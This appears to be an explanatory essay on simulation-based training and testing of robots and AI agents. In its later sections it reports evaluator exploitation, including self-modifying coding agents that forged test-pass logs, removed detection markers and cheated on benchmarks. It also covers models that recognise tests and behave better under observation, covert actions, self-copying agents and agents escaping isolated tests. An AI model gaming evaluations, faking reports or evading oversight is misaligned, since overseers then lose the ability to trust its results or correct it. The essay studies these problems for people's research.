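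Having agents build the sites could cut this cost sharply. If an agent used 10 million tokens for research, code and corrections, a site would cost $20 at the same price per token, or 0.2 cents per attempt. People would still have to choose useful tasks and check that the tests of success work, which could easily become the most expensive part.

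## Does what is learned in simulation work in the real world?

Practice in simulation is worthwhile only if the skills still work outside the simulator. Robots are a demanding test because they have to cope with friction, worn parts and people.

Simulation has other advantages besides speed. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything or hurting anyone. Developers can put two controllers in exactly the same situation, which is practically impossible with real robots. They also get an exact record of every position and speed, which they can use to judge the robot's actions during training even if the finished robot will have only cameras. And they can create rare and dangerous situations on demand, such as a person's hand next to the block the robot has to pick up.

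*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well the same controller does in each. When a controller does worse in the real world, the loss is also called the *sim-to-real gap*. No simulator is exact, but it doesn't have to be if the robot's behavior works in both worlds.

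### Where simulators go wrong

Physics is the most obvious source of error. Simulators usually treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid and use simplified rules for contact, while in reality parts bend and friction changes with speed. Few simulators include the drop in battery voltage under load, which makes the motors weakest just when the robot needs to accelerate hard.

Sensing errors can be even larger. OpenAI researchers trained a network on simulated images to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. When the training images all had the same lighting and colours, the network's estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones.

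The delay between sensing and acting is easy to forget because a simulator can respond instantly. The racing drone Swift takes 40 milliseconds to turn what it senses into a command. At 100 kilometres an hour it travels 1.1 metres in that time, so a controller that had practised without delay would steer as if the drone were about a metre behind its actual position.

People and other machines are the hardest part to simulate. Simulated humans mostly follow fixed patterns with a few basic reactions. A robot that practises among simulated people who always step aside may learn to drive straight at people.

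### Measuring, randomizing and correcting

One remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements of the real system. The OpenAI team sent the same commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one, then adjusted the simulated joints to make the two move as similarly as possible. They also found that the real hand's fingers bend at one joint before the next, and added a simulated tendon to reproduce this.

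Another remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulation during training so that the robot can't depend on any one version of it. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides the method into randomizing what the robot sees, such as lighting and textures, and randomizing the physics, such as masses and friction.

For example, a delivery robot has to stop within one metre of noticing a glass door. At v metres per second on a floor with friction coefficient μ, it slides v² / (2 × 9.8 × μ) metres before stopping. The developers don't know that the real coefficient is 0.5. They reward speed and heavily penalise crashes, so the robot learns the highest speed that is safe on every floor it practises on.

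| Friction in training | Speed learned | Stopping distance on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 3.4 m/s | 1.2 m, through the door |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.8 m/s | 0.8 m |
| 0.05 to 1 | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 m |

The middle range includes the real floor and makes the robot only slightly slower than the ideal 3.1 m/s. The widest range includes floors as slippery as ice, so the robot moves very slowly on every floor. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) warns of the same effect in walking robots, and *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped until the researchers varied it too much.

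A robot with a memory can avoid part of this trade-off. It could tap the brakes once, measure how quickly it slows down and choose its speed accordingly.

Developers can also collect a little real data and use it to correct the simulator or fine-tune the controller. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), controllers trained with plain randomization and no real data tend to do worse in the real world than those whose training adapts to real-world conditions.

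### OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, relied mainly on randomization. Their network for controlling a five-fingered hand learned entirely in simulation, from about 13,000 years of experience collected over several months. An ordinary program calculated which faces to turn, and the network learned to turn them without dropping the cube.

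The researchers could not simulate the cube accurately, so they started with a single simulated world and had a program widen the range of conditions whenever the network performed well. The network had a memory, which it seems to have used to adjust to the conditions it was in. In simulated trials, each flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds less after some practice than on the first attempt. When the researchers wiped the network's memory partway through, it slowed down and had to adjust again.

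They then tested each version ten times on the real hand, with a scramble that needed 26 quarter turns to solve, about the most any cube requires.

| Training | How the hand sensed the turned faces | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
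| Automatic widening, long run | Sensors in the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, longest run | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, longest run | Cameras only | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

On an easier task, turning a plain block to up to 50 requested positions in a row, two controllers with similar scores in simulation performed very differently on the real hand. The controller trained on ranges chosen by people averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best controller trained on automatically widened ranges averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32 on the real hand.

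Akkaya and colleagues also retested a controller from their earlier work that had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. Its score fell to 4, presumably because they had changed the hardware since, so even successful transfer from simulation may not last.

### The Swift drone

Swift needed much less practice. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained Swift's controller for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight on the race track, while external cameras measured the drone's exact position.

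The researchers used these recordings to correct the simulator in two ways. The first correction added realistic errors to the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifts when fast flight blurs the camera image. The second corrected the physics by looking up the five most similar moments in the recorded flight. The controller then practised for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, without randomization of the drone's physics.

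Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. It beat Alex Vanover in 5 of 9, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 of 9. Its best race was half a second faster than any human's. Swift had some advantages, including onboard motion sensors and a much shorter reaction time than the pilots' 220 milliseconds, although the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast.

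Swift lost ten races, four because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate and two because it was slower. The collisions with opponents are consistent with its training, since the controller has no information about the other drone. Swift also had not practised recovering from a crash, which the human pilots could often do. A change in lighting could also make it fail.

In simulated tests with realistic flight or sensor errors, a rival controller that used randomization instead of recorded data could not finish a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, so they also gave the rivals Swift's model of sensor errors. The rivals then did better, but only Swift's controller completed the track reliably.

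I don't think this makes measurement generally better than randomization. A drone in flight touches only air, and a short recording on one track captures most of what the simulator got wrong. A hand turning a cube keeps making and breaking contact at many points, which is much harder to measure. The hand also had to work without a recording of the exact routine it would later perform.

### Table tennis and tennis

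Ace, a table-tennis robot built by Sony AI, has some of the best-documented results since then. It learned by reinforcement learning. According to 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), a Chinese analysis of ball-playing robots, Ace used simulation and randomization to cope with the brief, sensitive contact between bat and ball. Nine cameras track the ball's position, and three more systems measure its spin.

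In April 2025, the table tennis robot Ace beat three of five elite players but lost to both professionals, according to Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026), a summary of the published study. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports that Ace returned 75% of serves and that its human opponents won most of their points with fast topspin shots.

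An improved Ace beat three of four new opponents in December 2025, losing to one of the two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including the world number 26. Ace can clearly play well outside a simulator. But Sony kept refining the robot, so the improvement over the year doesn't measure how well simulated training transferred.

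虎嗅网 also describes LATENT, a system that taught a humanoid robot to play tennis in simulation, starting from fragments of human movement. Its developers varied the ball's bounce only between 0.71 and 0.79, a narrow range that is suitable because bounce can be measured. At an exhibition in August 2026, a robot based on this work exchanged more than 20 shots with a person in each of three rallies.

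### Testing the simulator itself

Researchers can also use a simulator to test controllers that were trained elsewhere. To find out whether its scores predict real performance, they run the same controllers in the simulator and in the real world, then check whether the success rates agree and whether the controllers rank in the same order.

The *Pearson correlation* is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each controller, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that controller and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all the controllers, so a score of zero means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

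| | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C | Correlation | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 80% | 60% | 20% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simulator 2 | 60% | 65% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.13 |

Simulator 1 halves every success rate but still ranks these controllers in the right order. Simulator 2 gives rates that are closer to the real ones and highly correlated with them, but it ranks the wrong controller first. Simulator 1 would work better for an evolutionary search, which needs only the right order, but someone deciding whether a robot is safe to sell needs the real rates.

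Small tests make both measures unreliable. If a controller succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 20 real trials will typically be off by 11 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar controllers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correlation is unstable when controllers have similar real success rates. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs to calculate its correlations because four methods on one task are too few.

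Conventional physics simulators have a mixed record as tests of controllers. In *AutoEval* (2025), a simulator built for such tests sometimes matched reality well. But the controller Open-π₀, which often succeeded at putting a real eggplant in a sink, did very badly at the same task in simulation. Different controllers seem to depend on different details that the simulator gets wrong.

### Testing robots in generated video

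Researchers have also begun to test robot controllers inside video world models, so they don't have to build a physics simulation of every object. The controller responds to the pictures the model generates, and a person or another AI model judges whether the controller succeeded.

Google DeepMind's Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked this method with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers on five tasks in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The video model ranked the controllers accurately on familiar scenes but predicted lower success rates than they achieved in the real trials. The researchers also changed the scenes by adding toys, a coloured cloth or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best controller, the model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce performance most. Its predictions for that controller across the kinds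 of change had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results and a rank violation of 0.06. The controllers were harder to tell apart on new objects because they all did badly.

Tests in the model also revealed dangerous behaviour. When the simulated robot was asked to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the laptop on the scissors, and the real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props. But each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

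*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.983, from 540 attempts by six controllers. Its video model received the first picture and the whole sequence of the controller's actions, so the controllers did not have to react to generated images. That is probably an easier test than Google's. *PlayWorld* (2026), in which controllers did react to generated images, reports a correlation of 0.877 with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per controller.

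Other models make tasks look too easy. Both models compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, though the comparison used only five real trials per controller and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the problem to failed grasps that the video model shows as successes. On a line fitted to the baseline models' results, a true success rate of 10% corresponds to a predicted rate of about 18%. The true rates came from a physics simulator, not a real robot. Further training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

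This bias inflates the scores of weak controllers most, so it can also change the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a clearer failure in a comparison of three controllers on 17 tasks. A video model refines each prediction in several steps, and using fewer steps saves computation. With only two steps, a controller called Octo scored higher than another called OpenVLA in models whose internal representation was trained only to reconstruct images, the reverse of their real order. The order was correct in models whose representation was also trained to capture how scenes change over time.

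Good agreement between simulation and reality may also depend on which controllers researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank a controller that reaches new situations. This matters a great deal for evolutionary search, because its purpose is to produce controllers unlike earlier ones. The survey also describes a compromise for self-driving cars, in which a video model generates the camera images while conventional software handles the traffic and physics.

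### What transfers and what does not

Flying, walking and hitting a ball have transferred well from simulation to real robots. In these tasks, a few numbers can often describe the important physics, people can measure those numbers or vary them over a sensible range, and the robot can correct small errors as it goes. Simulation also predicts fairly well how robots will pick up and place familiar, solid objects, at least for comparing controllers.

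Handling small objects is harder, because a tiny error in friction or position can determine whether a grasp holds. Soft objects and liquids change shape in ways that take a lot of computation to simulate. Errors have more time to build up in long tasks, and tasks among people depend on human behaviour that nobody can yet simulate well.

For a search over many designs, it makes sense to test every candidate in simulation and run real trials only on the best few, although this approach would have discarded Open-π₀ on the eggplant task before any real trial. Real trials are becoming easier to run, since *AutoEval* reduced the human time they require by more than 99%.

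## When do good results in simulation mislead?

An evolutionary search in a simulator keeps the designs with the highest scores, regardless of why they scored well. Some of these designs are good, but others were lucky or happened to trigger an error in the simulator.

*Evaluator exploitation* means scoring well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. It requires no intention to cheat. If a random mutation raises the score by triggering a flaw, the candidate leaves more offspring, just as it would if the mutation had made it better at the task.

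### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even an unbiased evaluator overstates the winner's quality if its scores are noisy. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3, and each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. On average, only 3²/5², or 36%, of a candidate's measured lead over the average candidate is real.

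| Candidates tested | Winner's measured score | Winner's true score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 10.4 |

(These are averages over many searches, and they assume that both the true scores and the errors follow a bell curve.)

A larger search finds better candidates, but the overstatement in the winner's score grows faster than its quality. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the measured score by 8.5 points and the true score by only 3. Testing the winner again on new trials gives an unbiased score, because those trials played no part in choosing it.

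Retesting a candidate with the same evaluator doesn't reveal a flaw in the evaluator, because the flaw will produce the same high score again. Larger searches are also more likely to find flaws. If one candidate in a million triggers an error that gives a perfect score, a search of 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding such a candidate, while a search of ten million will almost certainly find one. Its descendants can then take over the population.

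### Perfect scores for broken designs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of misleadingly good results in simulation. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software created a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

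Another case involved GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and running tests on the results. In one experiment, a program scored well if its output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files, so the test had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

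These are the best stories from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often searches go wrong. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably selecting for something other than what the researcher intended. More careful arithmetic in the simulator would have prevented the problem with Feldt's braking software, but the GenProg case needed a different remedy because the program had changed the test itself.

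An agent that edits its own code has many more ways to do that. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine that a higher benchmark score means better coding ability. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped to build the system, reports cases where this kind of evidence was false. In one, an agent's language model wrote a fake log showing that its new code had passed every test, when the tests had not been run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent continued as if the code had passed.

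The researchers tried using the system to stop agents from inventing tool output. They wrote a function that detected invented output using special markers in the logs, and had the system improve its score on that function. Many of the resulting agents did invent less. But some got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The researchers noticed because they had a record of every change to the code.

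Cheating can also become less common as a search goes on, as it did in Weco's AIDE², whose outer loop rewrites a research agent. Noqta reports that on a benchmark for writing graphics-chip kernels, the starting agent cheated in 63% of cases and the final one in 34%. The agent that Weco's experts had tuned by hand cheated in 42%. Without being told to, the outer loop had added fixed checks on the agent's output, a step that discards statistical outliers, and warnings in the prompt against overfitting.

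### Hidden tests and separate evaluators

Noqta credits AIDE²'s improvement to hidden tests. The research agents worked with public scores, but the outer loop selected them on private ones, so a trick that raised only the public score gave an agent no advantage. That explanation is plausible. Running the same search with selection on public scores would show how much the hidden tests contributed. The remaining rate of cheating, a third of cases, is also still high.

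Hidden tests work best against tricks that depend on the details of the visible tests, but they don't catch a flaw that both sets share. If Feldt had kept half of his simulated aircraft for a hidden test, the braking software would have scored perfectly on those too. Also, when 1,000 candidates compete on the same hidden test, the winner's score overstates its quality, as in the table, so researchers need a final set of tests that played no part in selection.

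Researchers also have to keep the tests hidden from the agent. Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that obtained the hidden answers to a benchmark, and says that stronger models do this more often. Running the evaluator on a separate machine, as AgentDiscover does, stops a candidate from deleting files or editing the scoring code. A candidate can still exploit errors in the simulator's physics, because it only has to take the ordinary test to do so.

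A second evaluator can help when the first one's physics is wrong, provided it makes different errors. If each evaluator overrates one candidate in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both overrate only one in a million. If both use the same physics engine, the second may add almost nothing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measures the problem with two evaluators. Its agents try to raise a score that takes little compute, and the researchers check the resulting code on more realistic, held-out tasks.

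The usual remedy is to fix each flaw after a search finds it. This eventually worked for GenProg, but Lehman and colleagues also describe a case where it didn't. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next search found an arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

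### When nobody sets the score

Outside a laboratory, the evaluator may be a set of rules that are hard to fix. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, discusses research on models that earn rewards within the rules of social institutions. These models learn to look for ways to follow a rule technically while defeating its purpose. Clark expects automated systems to overwhelm many policy processes in this way.

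AI systems could also evolve without a designed score, through competition alone. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. In the "breeder" scenario, which covers all the searches described so far, people decide what counts as fit and control which systems reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, the systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whichever versions spread best become common.

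Selection may then favour the agents that spread fastest over the most useful ones, even if no one intends this and the agents have no goals of their own. Suppose one version of an agent does good work and its numbers grow by 10% a week. Another does worse work but puts more effort into copying itself, and its numbers grow by 30% a week. If the second version starts with one copy for every 999 of the first, it will be the majority after 42 weeks.

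In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, short programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray did not score them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that lacked the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. The neighbours then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved that preyed on the first ones.

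Müller and his colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous, but not safe. Farmers have kept control of cattle partly because producing more milk doesn't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes this comparison in a figure.

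The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that today's AI is domesticated, like a dog, and that natural selection makes creatures selfish only when they compete to reproduce without human control.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a deployed chatbot gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because deceiving people successfully does not affect how many copies of it will exist. On this view, what looks like deception is only an imitation of deceptive people.

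In an evolutionary search, a program that fools the evaluator leaves more descendants. Boudry says this kind of feedback is missing, which seems right about a chatbot answering questions but less so about a candidate in such a search. The breeder can remove the program, but only after noticing the trick.

The two sides are closer on what to do. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He objects to the precautionary principle, which Müller and his colleagues invoke, because it tends to ignore what people lose when they forgo a technology. In their paper, Müller and his colleagues accept that known agents can't yet fully replicate themselves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) are more worried, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting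 or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. For copying to lead to evolution, the copies must also inherit differences that affect how well they spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

### Testing values in a closed world

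Developers who want trustworthy AI could select for good behaviour as well as ability, but testing how an AI would use great power is dangerous in the real world. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) therefore proposes testing AI agents in a "simbox", a closed simulated world where they grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without finding out that it is a simulation.

The agents would have no access to the internet or to human knowledge of computers. Their worlds would be historical or fantasy settings, with magic in place of technology, so an agent could discover something as powerful as a nuclear weapon without learning what a computer is. Human judges would watch how the agents treated one another and could inspect the agents' thoughts. The judges' scores would never reach the agents, so the agents could not learn to please the judges.

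In the most ambitious test, one agent gains complete power over its world. It can give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or keep its power forever at their expense. Developers would repeat such tests with many designs and retrain the best one for use in the real world. Cannell thought this could require as little as one additional training run, since developers have to make many exploratory runs anyway.

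He worries less about agents escaping than about agents becoming religious. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so good behaviour would reveal little about its values. He suggests designing worlds whose belief systems include either no such judgment or one that rewards something unrelated to kindness.

A sympathetic reviewer, in *Blog post review*, doubts that developers would have enough computing power to make the simulation realistic enough. A simulated village might expose a psychopath but not show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world with few resources might also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. A bigger and richer world would solve both problems, but it would take more computation and may give the agent more ways to discover that it is in a simulation. Cannell replied that most of the computation goes into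 the agents rather than the world, and that games already fill large worlds with simple characters. He agreed that the test needs enough other agents and enough variety among them.

I think two other problems are larger. First, the final system would learn in a different world from the system that passed the test, and the same design might learn different values there. Second, the proposal doesn't fit the AI that companies have since built. Language models learn from human text, including discussions of simulations and AI tests. Cannell warned against giving untested AI that knowledge, partly because an agent that knew about the simulation could spoil the test.

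### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. A much simpler version can evolve in programs that have no understanding. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

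Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment, but some programs now performed at random the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He succeeded only when he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed the faster programs as they appeared.

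Language models can recognise tests they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. However, asking the question drew the models' attention to the possibility of a test.

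Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that, in about 13% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, the model said unprompted that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that part of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them.

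OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found a similar effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the fall may therefore not carry over to real use.

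By February 2026, models' recognition of tests had begun to prevent some testing. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in a preliminary test, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. These figures come from different tests and from models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show a trend. Counting remarks may also miss many cases, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

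If a model can tell when it is being tested, its results could understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. It will misbehave in 1% of tests overall, but in 5% of real uses if it never mistakes real use for a test.

### What a thousand clean runs can show

Müller and his colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex evolved AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry answers that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a rare failure in one dog does limited harm, while developers may run a single AI model millions of times, so a rare failure could happen many times.

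The *rule of three* gives the number of tests needed. If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

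p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. If people use the system a million times, it could fail about 3,000 times, though it may never fail. To bring the plausible rate down to one failure in a million uses, developers would need three million runs without a failure. At a dollar each, roughly the price of the earlier attempts on imitation websites, those runs would cost $3 million, and developers would need even more runs if one failed.

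Selection weakens this evidence further. A candidate that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If a search tests 1,000 such candidates, about 50 of them will have perfect records. Citing one of those records would be the same mistake as trusting the winner's score in the table, and the chosen candidate would again need to be tested on a new set of runs.

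The rule also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. A thousand runs of nearly the same situation may provide little more evidence than one. A robot that fails only on wet floors will pass every test in a simulator that has only dry floors. Evaluation awareness is a worse problem, because the test itself changes the behaviour. Three million clean runs would then show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test. It helps to make tests more realistic and to monitor the system in real use, as Ofria eventually did with his programs.

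Testing can also cause harm. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real systems outside them. This risk matters especially for evolutionary search, which runs thousands of programs that nobody has checked. Its isolation has to contain even the most dangerous program it produces, including one that selection would then discard.
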